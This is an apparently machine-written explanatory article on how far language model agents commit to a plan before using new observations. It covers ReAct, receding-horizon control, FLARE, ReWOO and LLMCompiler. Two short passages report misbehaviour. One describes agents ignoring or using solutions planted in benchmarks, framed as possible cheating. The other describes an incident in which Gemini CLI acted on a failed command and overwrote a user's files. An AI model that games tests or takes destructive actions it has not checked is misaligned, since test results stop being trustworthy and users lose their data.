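# How far language model agents should commit to a plan before acting on new observations

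## What does it mean for an agent to commit to a plan?

A language model agent is a large language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a web search, a file edit or a payment, and reading what they return. Most tasks need more than one call, so the model usually works from some plan for the calls ahead, whether or not it writes the plan down. The agent commits to that plan to the extent that it carries out steps without letting new information change them. It can reconsider the plan after every step, run the whole plan before reading any results, or do something in between. How far it should commit depends mostly on how much time and computation it takes to check results along the way and how much harm a mistake would do.

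### The agent loop

The program around the model runs a short loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that works on the user's own machine. The program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, which may take hundreds of calls.

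According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model only produces a structured request, or tool call, containing a tool's name and arguments. Ordinary code performs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. This result, such as a list of flights or an error message, is the observation. A single reply from the model may contain several tool calls, in which case the program runs them all before the model reads any of the results. So an agent doesn't need a special planning component to take several actions between observations.

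An agent needs to observe because it usually does not know everything about its environment, a condition called partial observability. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines it to mean that the task description omits some facts about the starting state, and the agent can learn them only by acting. In Coin Collector, one of the paper's two test environments, the agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but must try doors to learn how the rooms connect. When the researchers gave the model the full floor plan, cautious and bold planners mostly performed alike. One would expect this, because a long commitment is risky only to the extent that the plan depends on something the agent has not checked.

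Because one observation rarely reveals the whole state, agents choose each action based on the history so far. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) writes the history at step $t$ as $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $o$ is an observation and each $a$ is an action. It treats the agent as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next action. In practice $c_t$ is a growing text log, which *Belief-State Engine* (2026) argues is the weakness of the standard design. According to the paper, an agent under partial observability needs a compact summary that keeps everything in the history relevant to the hidden state, such as a probability for each unknown fact, and no amount of reasoning over raw text will recover one. The claim that reasoning can't recover such a summary is very strong, but there is good experimental support for the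 milder worry that a fact can be in the log and have no effect on what the agent does next.

### Three quantities

"How far ahead does the agent plan?" can mean at least three things. The planning horizon is how many future steps the plan covers. The execution depth is how many of those steps the agent carries out before it uses a new observation to make any decision. The replanning frequency is how often it writes a new plan. The execution depth cannot exceed the planning horizon, but otherwise the three can vary separately.

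The literature often conflates horizon and depth. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) defines the planning horizon as the number of steps planned before execution. It then compares an agent that plans one step and runs it with an agent that plans the whole task and runs the plan until a call fails. Horizon and depth change together in that comparison, so it cannot show how well an agent would perform if it made a long plan but executed it one step at a time. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, uses "horizon" differently, to mean the number of sequential decisions a task requires. In this sense, a fifty-step task has a horizon of fifty even for an agent that never plans more than three steps ahead.

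Replanning frequency is the easiest of the three to overlook, because it is easily confused with how often the agent observes. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Its agent receives an observation at every step and uses it to choose the next action. The agent also makes a binary choice, $d_t$. It writes a new plan if $d_t = 1$ and keeps the old one if $d_t = 0$. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, write a plan every $k$ steps, for $k$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, over 100 runs in each of two environments: Crafter, a survival game modelled on Minecraft, and a search through a graph whose nodes the agent discovers as it moves. They also ran an agent that never planned. Intermediate frequencies gave the best results in both environments. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most. Paglieri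 and colleagues attribute this to instability, since each new plan may send the agent in a slightly different direction before it has finished following the last one. All the agents observed equally often, so the differences came from how often they replanned.

Working systems also separate reading an observation from revising the plan. Codex CLI gives the model one tool for running shell commands and another, "update_plan", for changing the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan first and execute afterwards, adds a model call after each step. In that call, the model reads the history and either continues with the existing plan, writes a new one or ends the task.

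An agent may also receive an observation and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in three benchmarks and counted how often agents that came across a solution used it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. The gap was larger on AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email and calendars. One AppWorld command returns the complete solution, and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, read about this command in 97.54% of runs but called it in only 0.53%.

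Some of this could be restraint, since a model trained not to cheat has a reason to leave a file called "solution" alone. But on Terminal-Bench, giving gpt-oss-120b a larger reasoning budget raised the share of discovered solutions that it used from about 18% to 46%, which looks more like inattention than restraint. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports related behaviour where cheating is not an issue. When an action had an unexpected effect, many agents overlooked it and continued with their original strategy. The definition of execution depth therefore counts only observations that the agent uses. An agent that checks the result of every call but ignores what it finds still has an execution depth of several steps.

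### Where the main designs sit

In ReAct (Yao and colleagues, 2022), the model reasons in words, makes one call and reads the result before deciding on the next, so its execution depth is one. In plan-then-execute designs, the agent writes the full plan and then runs it, so horizon and depth both extend to the end of the task unless something triggers a new plan. Receding-horizon designs plan many steps ahead but execute only a small part of the plan before planning again. For example, *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes FLARE, which simulates what would follow each candidate action, executes only the next action and plans again from the resulting state.

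The word "planning" can cause confusion in descriptions of ReAct. Paglieri and colleagues treat ReAct as a method that always plans, while Wang and colleagues fault it for having no explicit lookahead, meaning that it never simulates the consequences of an action before taking it. Both descriptions are fair, because the first concerns how often the model deliberates and the second concerns how it evaluates the future. The original method was looser than either suggests. Its written thoughts could contain a plan of several steps ("I need to search x, find y, then find z"), and for tasks with many actions Yao and colleagues let the model decide when to write a thought. On their question-answering tasks, the model read every result but still frequently got stuck repeating its previous thought and action.

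### Booking a trip

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a three-day business trip. The agent makes a plan of five steps:

1. search for flights
2. check the user's calendar
3. reserve a refundable hotel room
4. buy a non-refundable plane ticket
5. email the itinerary to the people the user will visit

The calendar turns out to have a meeting on the second day that the user cannot move. The planning horizon is always five steps, and only the execution depth varies.

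At a depth of one, the agent reads the flight list, then the calendar, and learns of the clash before booking anything. It can then look for other dates or ask the user.

At a depth of three, the agent sends the first three calls together, and the flight list, the calendar clash and a hotel confirmation come back at the same time. The agent now has a room for the wrong dates and has to cancel it, which costs little during the free cancellation period. The user was somewhat lucky, because if the plan had put the ticket before the hotel, the agent would have bought the ticket before seeing the clash. To avoid this, the agent has to read its results between the calendar check and the purchase, as it would have done if it had run two steps and then three.

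At a depth of five, the agent runs the whole plan open-loop, meaning that no observation affects any decision until the end. It has not seen any flights when it writes the plan, so the purchase call has to use a placeholder for the search result. The full-plan agents of Otani and colleagues work this way, with later calls that refer to the output of earlier ones by number. The flight details pass from one call to the next without the model reading them. By the time it reads the results, it has already spent the ticket money and sent the email. The agent can cancel the hotel and send a correction, but someone may already have made plans based on the first email.

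| Execution depth | Steps completed when the agent learns of the clash | Left to put right | Model calls if there is no clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flight search, calendar check | Nothing | 6 |
| 3 | The above and the hotel reservation | Cancel the hotel | 3 |
| 5 | All five | Cancel the hotel, absorb the cost of the ticket, correct the email | 2 |

The last column includes the model's closing message to the user.

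Replanning when a call fails is a common safeguard for long commitments, but it would not have helped here because no call failed. The calendar tool returned a valid answer that ruined the plan. A depth of one doesn't protect the agent by itself either. An agent that reads the calendar entry but keeps its old plan buys the same useless ticket as the agent that ran all five steps without checking the results, and it has used extra computation to check each result.

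### What a look costs and what a false assumption costs

Each look requires at least one more round trip to the model, and later looks involve more text because the prompt carries the whole history. Bolin notes that the total data sent over a conversation therefore grows with the square of its length. Providers soften this by reusing the computation for the unchanged part of the prompt, so the computation needed grows roughly linearly. Even so, in the question-answering tasks of Otani and colleagues, looking after every step took about two to three times as many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) as running a full plan, with no clear gain in accuracy. Paglieri and colleagues also consider the time spent waiting, which was effectively zero in their turn-based games but would not be for a robot.

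An agent can also do damage when it acts on something false. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a case from July 2025, based on a single user's report. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, tried to create a folder. The command failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and tried to move the user's files into the missing folder. The moves overwrote all but one of the files, presumably because each file took the missing folder's name and replaced the one before it. Attempts to recover them reportedly failed. One more call, to list the directory before the first move, would probably have exposed the mistake.

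Huang and colleagues measured both costs in the same experiment. Their conservative agents planned using only facts they had observed, while their aggressive agents guessed every missing fact, planned all the way to the goal and replanned when the environment rejected an action. Success rates were similar. In Coin Collector without hints about the layout, the aggressive agents saved few model calls and made far more failed attempts. With statistical hints, such as that one room lies west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the conservative agents, though they still failed more often. In simulated household tasks where the model wrote a formal problem description for a separate planning program, however, the conservative version failed more.

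The 40% is probably close to a best case for bold commitment. Huang and colleagues computed the hints from the same problems they tested on, so the hints were perfectly accurate, and the models treated the more probable ones almost as facts. Failed moves also did little harm, because when the simulator rejects a move, the agent stays where it was and loses only one attempt. The researchers recommend aggressive commitment where reliable hints exist and mistakes are easy to reverse, as with a wrong click on a familiar website, and conservative commitment where mistakes are hard to reverse, as in an automated laboratory protocol. They tested neither setting. The trip plan contains both kinds of step. A flight search for the wrong week does no harm, but an airline will accept payment for a ticket the passenger cannot use, and the agent will get no error message.

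## Why plan several steps ahead but execute only the first?

An agent that reads every result can still choose badly, because the step that looks best now may make later steps harder. Receding-horizon planning lets the agent consider later steps without committing to them. In the strictest form, the agent executes only the first step of each plan. The later steps mainly help it judge the first one, and it may never carry them out.

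### The idea in control engineering

The method comes from control engineering, where it is usually called model predictive control. Oil refineries and chemical plants have used it since the 1970s to choose settings for processes that don't behave exactly as predicted. As *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) describes it, the controller repeatedly plans a sequence of settings over a limited stretch of the future and applies only the first.

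At time $t$, in state $s_t$, the planner looks for the actions $a_t, \ldots, a_{t+H-1}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} r(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) + V(s_{t+H})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for one step, $H$ is the planning horizon, and $V$ estimates how well things will go after the horizon ends. The agent then runs a loop:

1. find the best sequence of $H$ actions from the current state
2. execute only $a_t$
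3. observe the new state
4. shift the window forward by one step and start again

If $H = 1$ and $V = 0$, the policy considers only the immediate reward. Control theorists call this the greedy policy, according to *Introduction to Approximate DP and Model Predictive Control* (2009), a chapter of lecture notes.

### A cheap flight

Suppose the agent from the trip example has to choose a flight, then a transfer into town, then a hotel. It can fly to an outlying airport for $120 or to the city airport for $200. The cheaper flight leaves a day early, so the user needs a third hotel night. The reward for each step is minus its price.

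| Flight | Transfer | Hotel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying airport, $120 | Coach, $60 | Three nights, $330 | $510 |
| Outlying airport, $120 | Taxi, $90 | Three nights, $330 | $540 |
| City airport, $200 | Train, $10 | Two nights, $220 | $430 |
| City airport, $200 | Taxi, $30 | Two nights, $220 | $450 |

A greedy agent buys the $120 flight. An agent that plans two steps ahead compares $180 with $210 and buys the same flight. Only an agent that plans all three steps finds the $430 trip. If the ticket is non-refundable, replanning after the purchase can't repair the mistake, because the best trip still available costs $510.

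The two-step planner could also have chosen correctly with a rough value for $V$, as long as it estimated that the hotel would cost at least $30 more after the early flight. Overestimating both hotel bills by $100 would not have changed its choice. The lecture notes make the general point that the end value only has to get the differences between states right.

The example also shows why the agent should stop after the first step. Suppose it buys the city flight and then finds that the railway line is closed. It replans, takes the taxi and pays $450 in total. An agent that had executed the whole plan would already have paid for the train.

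### What control theory guarantees

There is a theorem in favour of this kind of replanning. Let $J_{\text{open}}$ be the expected cost of the best open-loop plan, which fixes every action at the start. Let $J_{\text{replan}}$ be the expected cost for an agent that computes the best open-loop plan, executes its first action, observes, and then computes the best open-loop plan for the rest of the task. Then

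$$J_{\text{replan}} \le J_{\text{open}}$$

The lecture notes take this result from *Dynamic Programming and Optimal Control*, the textbook on which Bertsekas (2015) based his *Lecture Slides*. After each observation, the agent can still follow the rest of its old plan, and it switches only to a plan whose expected cost, given what it now knows, is no higher. Replanning therefore can't raise the expected cost averaged over everything the agent might observe, and the same argument applies at every later step.

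The theorem assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the state, how likely each disturbance is and how bad each outcome is. It also assumes that the agent turns its history into correct probabilities for the current state, always finds the best plan through to the end of the task, and can observe and plan without penalty. Even under these assumptions, the result is not "terribly exciting", according to the lecture notes, because a plan that ignores disturbances is often a very poor benchmark.

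A language model planner violates nearly all of these assumptions. Its predictions of what a tool call will do are guesses, it works from a text log instead of probabilities, and each new plan uses tokens. The most damaging difference is probably that the model writes a plausible plan, not necessarily the best one. A new plan can therefore be worse than the rest of the old one, so the proof no longer holds. This fits the graph-search result of Paglieri and colleagues, in which the agent that replanned at every step backtracked the most.

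Replanning after each action can even do worse than the best open-loop plan, which is fixed in advance and ignores new observations. The lecture notes describe a common shortcut that sometimes has this result. The planner replaces each uncertain quantity with one typical value, finds the best plan for that case, executes the first action and repeats. For example, suppose a tight flight connection works 90% of the time and missing it costs $500, while a safer itinerary costs $20 more. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome books the tight connection, at an expected cost of $50. The best open-loop plan, which accounts for both outcomes, is to pay the extra $20. If the user misses the connection, replanning at the airport doesn't recover the $500. A model that writes out only one prediction of how the task will go is planning in the same way.

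The shortcut works very well when perturbations are small. According to *On the Feedback Law in Stochastic Optimal Nonlinear Control* (2020), an agent that ignores the noise, plans to the end of the task and replans after each step performs within order $\epsilon^4$ of the best possible policy, where $\epsilon$ measures the size of the perturbation. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore shrinks the bound on the loss by a factor of sixteen. But a calendar clash is a large perturbation, because it invalidates the whole plan.

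A related guarantee may suit language model agents better. Suppose an agent already has a way of acting, called the base policy. The agent simulates taking each candidate action and then following the base policy to the end of the task, and it executes the action with the lowest total cost. This is called rollout, and the lecture notes prove that it performs at least as well as the base policy if the simulated costs are correct. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (2021) treats model predictive control as a form of rollout.

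Replanning can improve performance greatly. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which the parameters of a simple system move away from the values its controller was designed for. The old controller then performs poorly, while replanning by rollout with the new parameters comes very close to the optimum. However, the planner in this example knows the new parameters, while an agent using an unfamiliar website doesn't have that kind of knowledge.

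### How FLARE works

Wang and colleagues built FLARE to bring receding-horizon planning to language model agents. They model ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, in which the agent scores each possible next action and takes the highest-scoring one. Their main test is question answering over a knowledge graph, a network of things linked by their relations. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent starts at the film and takes two actions, following one link to the director and another to the director's birthplace.

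Before every real action, FLARE runs 16 simulations that look up to three steps ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that builds a tree of possible futures and spends more effort on the promising branches:

1. Starting from the current state, the search moves down the tree. At each state it follows the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\log N(s) / (N(s,a)+1)}$. $Q$ is the average score of the simulated paths that used this action, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
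2. When the search reaches a state it has not expanded, the language model proposes at most eight actions, and the search ignores all others.
3. The language model scores the simulated path as a whole by comparing it with other sampled paths. If the path closely resembles one that the model has already scored, FLARE reuses the old score.
4. The score passes back to every action on the path and updates each action's $Q$.
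5. After the last simulation, the agent executes the first action with the highest $Q$. It observes the new state and starts a new search.

Eight candidates per state allow up to 512 three-step paths, so 16 simulations cover only a small share of them. Limiting the number of candidates helps the search use those simulations well. When Wang and colleagues removed the limit, average accuracy with the small model Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.9% to 69.5%. Making up the loss took 61,000 tokens instead of 21,000.

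Wang and colleagues write that this pruning does not influence the values of actions. That is true of the actions that remain, but the agent can never choose an action that the model did not propose. If the right first step looks unpromising and many other actions are available, FLARE may discard it before simulating anything.

### What the three propositions assume

Wang and colleagues support the design with three propositions. According to Proposition 3.1, a greedy agent can do arbitrarily badly. In the proof, the agent chooses between two actions, $a$ and $b$, and $a$ has the higher score. Action $a$ leads to no reward, while $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The greedy agent takes $a$ and misses out on $M$, which can be arbitrarily large.

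The proof works because it allows the score to be unrelated to later outcomes. A language model's preference for an action may well reflect those outcomes. A model that has learned that early flights mean extra hotel nights may choose the city flight without simulating anything. If the score equalled the true long-term value, the greedy choice would be optimal. So the proposition shows that greedy choice can fail badly, but not how often it does in real models.

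Proposition 3.2 extends the result to beam search, which keeps the $B$ best partial paths instead of one. The proof adds $B+1$ decoy actions that all score higher than the right one, so the search drops the right one at the first step. This again assumes that the search ranks paths only by accumulated step scores, and it requires more decoys than the beam can hold, so at least nine for the beam of eight in the experiments. The same construction could make FLARE miss the right action, because FLARE considers at most eight candidates, if the model picked them by the same misleading score.

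According to Proposition 3.3, there are environments in which every agent that relies on step scores alone earns nothing, while an agent with one step of lookahead earns the maximum. However, the proof adds up two rewards, one for a candidate action and one for the action after it. Under the definition in Wang and colleagues' appendix, a lookahead of one counts only the first reward, so both candidate actions would appear worthless and the tie-break would select the wrong one. The result holds for two steps of lookahead, provided the agent simulates with the environment's true rules and rewards.

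The propositions compare lookahead with no lookahead, not one-step commitment with full commitment, and they assume that every action has a known effect. Under that assumption, an agent that had found the best complete plan could execute all of it without loss, because it would learn nothing new from its observations. Wang and colleagues defend one-step commitment by arguing that the model's scores are unreliable, so an agent that commits to a long plan carries an early misjudgement through the whole task. Replanning lets the agent run new simulations and look one step further. The argument is sensible, but it needs experimental support because the proofs do not cover it.

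### What the tests found

In the knowledge-graph tests, Wang and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph that was certain to contain a path to the answer. They used three sets of questions, two existing agent frameworks and four models from 2024, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. FLARE had the highest accuracy in every combination. On ComplexWebQuestions, the set with the lowest scores, average accuracy was 59.8% for greedy choice, 63.3% for beam search, 66.5% for simple two-step lookahead and 71.8% for FLARE. In one of the frameworks, Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE scored 58.1% on this set, almost the same as GPT-4o, a much stronger model, with greedy choice.

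The researchers also measured how often each method's first step was a trap, meaning an action that ranked among the best by its immediate score but led to a much worse part of the graph than some alternative. The greedy agent chose a trap 55.6% of the time, compared with 23.6% for simple lookahead and 17.8% for FLARE. Beam search did worst, at 71.9%. The greedy figure is high partly because a trap, by definition, scores well on the measure that the greedy agent maximises, so it is not an error rate for ordinary decisions. Comparing simple lookahead with greedy choice is more informative, because both use the same step scores and only lookahead adds them up over several steps.

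The methods performed about equally well when every agent had to take a correct first action, and they all failed when the first action had to be a trap. Much of the benefit of lookahead in these tests therefore seems to come from getting the first step right.

Most questions in ComplexWebQuestions also need only two to four steps, and those in WebQSP, another of the sets, need one or two. A three-step search often reaches the answer, so the agent seldom has to judge an unfinished path. A coding task with hundreds of tool calls would be a much harder test of the method.

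### Does one-step commitment explain the gain?

The closest thing to a direct test of commitment uses ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. Using GPT-4o-mini on 200 tasks, Wang and colleagues report success rates of 77.8% for FLARE and 73.5% for a Monte Carlo tree search they label fully committed. Both methods simulate possible futures and use the results to evaluate earlier actions, and the researchers' table lists commitment as the only difference between them.

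That label alone does not show that commitment caused the gain. Wang and colleagues do not say how the baseline pruned its candidates, how it scored paths, or whether it kept a memory of the scored paths. They write that their strategies differ in how they evaluate future outcomes and pass the values back, which suggests that commitment was not the only difference. The gap is also small, at about nine tasks, and with 200 tasks each figure has a sampling error of about three percentage points.

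Another result in the table further weakens the case. A model trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, although the table lists it as fully committed with only partial lookahead. Training may have taught it much of what FLARE works out by search. All the models in the main comparison are old as of late 2026, and newer ones reason far more before they act. A greedy baseline built on a current model might fall into fewer traps, leaving less for an external search to add.

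*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison and gets the opposite result. In one test, a simulated robot fits objects into the compartments of a cupboard. One version of the agent generated a single action at a time, while the receding-horizon version planned five to ten actions, executed the first and planned again. Both had an execution depth of one, so only the planning horizon differed. The single-action version succeeded in 60.2% of cases and the receding-horizon version in 57.8%, using about five times as much computation. The receding-horizon version was half a point ahead on a second measure, so overall the extra planning does not seem to have improved performance.

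The single-action agent, however, proposed several actions, scored each with an internal model, and adjusted that model during the task by looking back at its own mistakes, such as a small object that blocked a large compartment. Its scores therefore contained information about the future, so its choices were not simply greedy. In terms of the receding-horizon formula, the agent had learned a good $V$ and didn't need a long $H$.

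### Letting the model imagine the future

FLARE's graph supplies the true result of every simulated action. Most environments do not, so the language model has to predict the results as well. *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this called Predictive-Decoding. Before each action, the model writes several possible continuations of the task, each a few steps long. The method then picks one at random, giving more weight to continuations the model assigns a higher probability, and the agent executes only the first action in it. Predictive-Decoding needs no extra training or search tree.

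The method relies on the observation that models judge an action better when they are also given the steps that follow it. Ma and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rate partly completed ALFWorld tasks and compared its ratings with those of people. The correlation was 0.133, and it rose to 0.291 when the model was also given three future steps. This is still weak, but it suggests that lookahead can help even when the same flawed model is judging.

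On ALFWorld with a limit of 20 steps, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 18.7% of tasks with ReAct and 44.0% with Predictive-Decoding, which used about 4.6 times as much computation. GPT-3.5 Turbo's success rate rose from 7.5% to 14.9%. These rates are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, who used a different model and set-up. Another test with GPT-3.5 Turbo kept a hand-written reward fixed and changed only the lookahead. The success rate was 7.5% without lookahead and 13.4% with six steps. These results support looking ahead, but they don't show how much of a plan to execute, because the ReAct agent also acts one step at a time.

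The benefit may shrink as models improve. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, Predictive-Decoding raised Llama-3's score by 7.2 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter version and 3.0 for the 70-billion version. But the larger model already scored 90.1%, so it had less room to improve.

Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, give the language model three separate jobs. It proposes actions, predicts the observation and reward that each would produce, and estimates the value of the state where the simulation stops. The planner typically looks three steps ahead with four actions per state, which means up to 84 simulated steps before each real one. For a candidate action it computes

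$$Q = r' - \lambda + \gamma \hat{V}(o')$$

where $r'$ is the predicted reward, $\lambda$ is a small penalty for using a step, $o'$ is the predicted observation, $\hat{V}$ is its estimated value and $\gamma$ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less.

After each attempt at a task, the model extracts short facts from what happened, such as the location of a hole in the ice in a grid game. It keeps only the facts that would have improved its predictions during that attempt. Holt and colleagues found that this planner earned more reward than ReAct and than methods that only search, and that most of the gain came from the facts. Better information about the environment apparently helped more than a larger search would have.

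### Failing to turn back

Replanning after every step ought to help an agent recover from its errors, since each new plan starts from the state it has reached, but agents often fail to recover even when they could. Ma and colleagues give an ALFWorld example where the task is to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The model picks up a mobile phone, to which it assigns a probability of 0.89, and walks to another table. It then tries to pick up the clock and fails, because an agent in ALFWorld can hold only one object. The researchers mark this as too late, but the agent could put the phone down and try again.

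Wang and colleagues measured how often agents on their knowledge graphs still reached the answer after their first error, meaning the first step that left every optimal path. The greedy agent recovered in 5.4% of cases, simple lookahead in 22.4% and FLARE in 29.7%. They call the errors of greedy agents "effectively irreversible", but an agent that has left every optimal path may still be able to reach the goal. Agents with lookahead recovered more often wherever in the task the first error occurred, so the greedy agent's failure to recover was probably due at least partly to how it chose its next steps.

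FLARE still failed to recover about 70% of the time. Wang and colleagues read 50 failed attempts for each method on each set of questions. Under greedy choice, the most common cause was an early action that looked good but ruined the rest of the task. Under FLARE, a larger share of failures came from agents that looped or stopped before they had finished. These failures can happen even when the environment allows recovery, because a looping agent can replan after every new observation and still arrive at the same bad plan.

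### When the trap lies beyond the horizon

Executing only one step before replanning lets an agent change its plan, but this helps only if the agent learns of a problem before taking the action that causes it. In the flight example, an agent that plans two steps ahead replans after every step and still pays $510, because it first considers the hotel bill when it chooses the transfer, after it has bought the ticket.

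Wang and colleagues prove how bad this can get. For a task of $T$ steps and a horizon of $H$, there are environments in which the agent falls short of the best possible total by at least

$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{T-1}{H+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward available in one step and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof divides the task into stretches and puts each reward one step beyond the horizon. The agent sees no difference between the right action and the decoy, and the tie-break always favours the decoy. With a horizon of three in a 20-step task, it misses four rewards. This is a worst case, and it assumes that the planner counts everything beyond the horizon as zero.

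A longer horizon is the obvious remedy, but the number of steps to simulate grows quickly. With four actions per state, a full tree of depth three contains 84 simulated steps and one of depth six contains 5,460. A longer horizon can also make the controller worse, as in an example from Bertsekas's textbook cited in the lecture notes. Ma and colleagues saw a small dip on GSM8K, where accuracy was 77.0% with one step of foresight, 76.4% with two and 78.5% with six, although the 0.6-point drop could be noise. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose steadily from 45.1% with one step to 57.3% with six.

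The alternative is to improve the end value, $V$. For controllers that must act fast, *Rollout Then Optimize* recommends shortening the horizon and making $V$ a better estimate of what comes after it. For a language model agent, $V$ could be a learned score, as in the cupboard experiment, or a rough rule such as "count the hotel nights", which takes one line in a prompt and would have saved the user $80.

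### When the simulation is wrong

Lookahead can also mislead an agent when its predictions are wrong. Suppose an agent's model wrongly predicts that an airline will refund any ticket within a day. Every simulated trip that starts with an early purchase looks safe, so the agent buys a ticket and receives a confirmation, as predicted. Replanning at this point doesn't help, because no observation has contradicted the false prediction about refunds. The error appears only when the agent requests a refund.

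Search can make such errors more likely to matter. The planner picks the action with the highest estimated value, and one way for an action to get a high estimate is for the model to be wrong about it in a favourable direction. Errors also build up over the simulated steps, since each prediction starts from the one before. Holt and colleagues use a bound in which the loss from a wrong simulation grows in proportion to

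$$\frac{\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the model's error in predicting a single step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the multiplier is already 100. They offer the bound as motivation for their design and did not measure $\delta$, so it shows how errors could grow and not how large they are in practice.

On a set of household tasks for a simulated robot, *Learning from Trials and Errors* reports 33.7% success for an agent that learned from its mistakes as it went and 15.4% for one that used a tree search over imagined outcomes. The same agent without learning or search succeeded 12.5% of the time, so learning added about 21 percentage points and search about 3. The search also used about five to eight times as much computation as the learning agent. The paper explains that whether an object fits or stays in place depends on physical details that the model cannot predict.

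Chen and colleagues associate simulated lookahead with the most uncertain environments and the largest sets of possible actions. A model's simulations are also most likely to be wrong in those environments. For a flight search or any other call that changes nothing, the agent can avoid this problem by making the call and reading the result instead of simulating it. It has to rely on simulation mainly for actions such as buying the ticket, where a wrong prediction does the most harm.

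## When does running a whole plan before looking work as well?

A useless lookup wastes only some tokens and time, so when a task consists mostly of lookups, an agent can reasonably write the whole plan first, run every step and read the results at the end. An agent that uses this plan-then-execute approach can't react partway through, but it calls the model far less often. Two studies from 2026 compared such agents with more cautious ones and found broadly similar success rates. Neither study included a step like buying a plane ticket, and whether the finding extends to such steps depends on why the rates were similar.

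### Plans with placeholders

The later steps of a plan often need results that don't exist yet when the model writes it. The usual solution is a placeholder. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, give the example of a user who asks how much Microsoft's market value must rise to exceed Apple's. Their system, LLMCompiler, has the model write three tasks:

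1. search for Microsoft's market value
2. search for Apple's market value
3. calculate the answer from `$1` and `$2`

The tasks form a directed acyclic graph, in which each task points to the tasks that need its result and no chain of tasks loops back to its start. Ordinary code runs the graph by starting every task whose inputs are ready, so here it runs both searches at the same time. It then replaces `$1` and `$2` with the results and runs the calculation. If the results require steps that weren't in the plan, the code can return the results to the model, which writes a new graph.

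*ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) described a simpler version a few months earlier. One model call writes the plan, with placeholders such as `#E1` for the evidence each step will return. Code runs the tools without ever revising the plan, and a second model call writes the answer from the plan and the evidence.

Xu and colleagues also worked out how many tokens this saves. Suppose a task takes $k$ steps, the fixed part of the prompt (instructions, examples and question) has $F$ tokens, and each step adds $m$ tokens of history. A step-by-step agent sends the fixed part with every call, along with everything that has happened so far. Its total input is

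$$kF + \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\,m$$

The whole-plan agent calls the model twice and sends at most about

$$2F + km$$

With $F = 1{,}000$ and $m = 300$, a five-step task takes 8,000 tokens step by step and 3,500 with a whole plan. A ten-step task takes 23,500 and 5,000, respectively. Each replan sends the fixed part and the history again, so the advantage shrinks if plans keep failing. Providers can also reuse earlier work on the unchanged part of a prompt, which makes the saving in computation smaller than the saving in tokens.

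### What the early tests showed

Xu and colleagues tested ReWOO with GPT-3.5 on six public sets of questions. On average it used 64% fewer tokens than ReAct and scored 4.4 percentage points higher. The researchers had not expected better accuracy, because an agent that reads each result should be able to choose better steps. To find the reason, they read 100 failed attempts by each agent and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. Commonly, ReAct got nothing useful from one tool, tried a second without success, and went back to the first. This could continue until the prompt reached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens. Eighteen of ReAct's failures hit that limit, compared with none of ReWOO's. Current models accept far longer prompts, so this part of ReWOO's advantage has probably gone.

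ReWOO also made mistakes that an agent reading its results might have avoided. For example, it planned to find a person's Wikipedia page and extract their age from it, but the page didn't give an age. The plan continued anyway because the search had succeeded.

In another test, Xu and colleagues made every tool return "No evidence found". On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, ReAct's accuracy fell from 40.8% to zero and ReWOO's from 42.4% to 13.2%. They count ReWOO's smaller drop as robustness, but the same model answered 37.8% of the questions correctly without tools, so both agents would have done better by ignoring the broken tools.

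Kim and colleagues report that LLMCompiler ran up to 3.7 times faster than ReAct and cost up to 6.7 times less. Both maximums come from film recommendation questions whose searches don't depend on one another. Much of the speedup came from running searches in parallel. That no longer requires a whole plan, because current models can request several tool calls in one reply.

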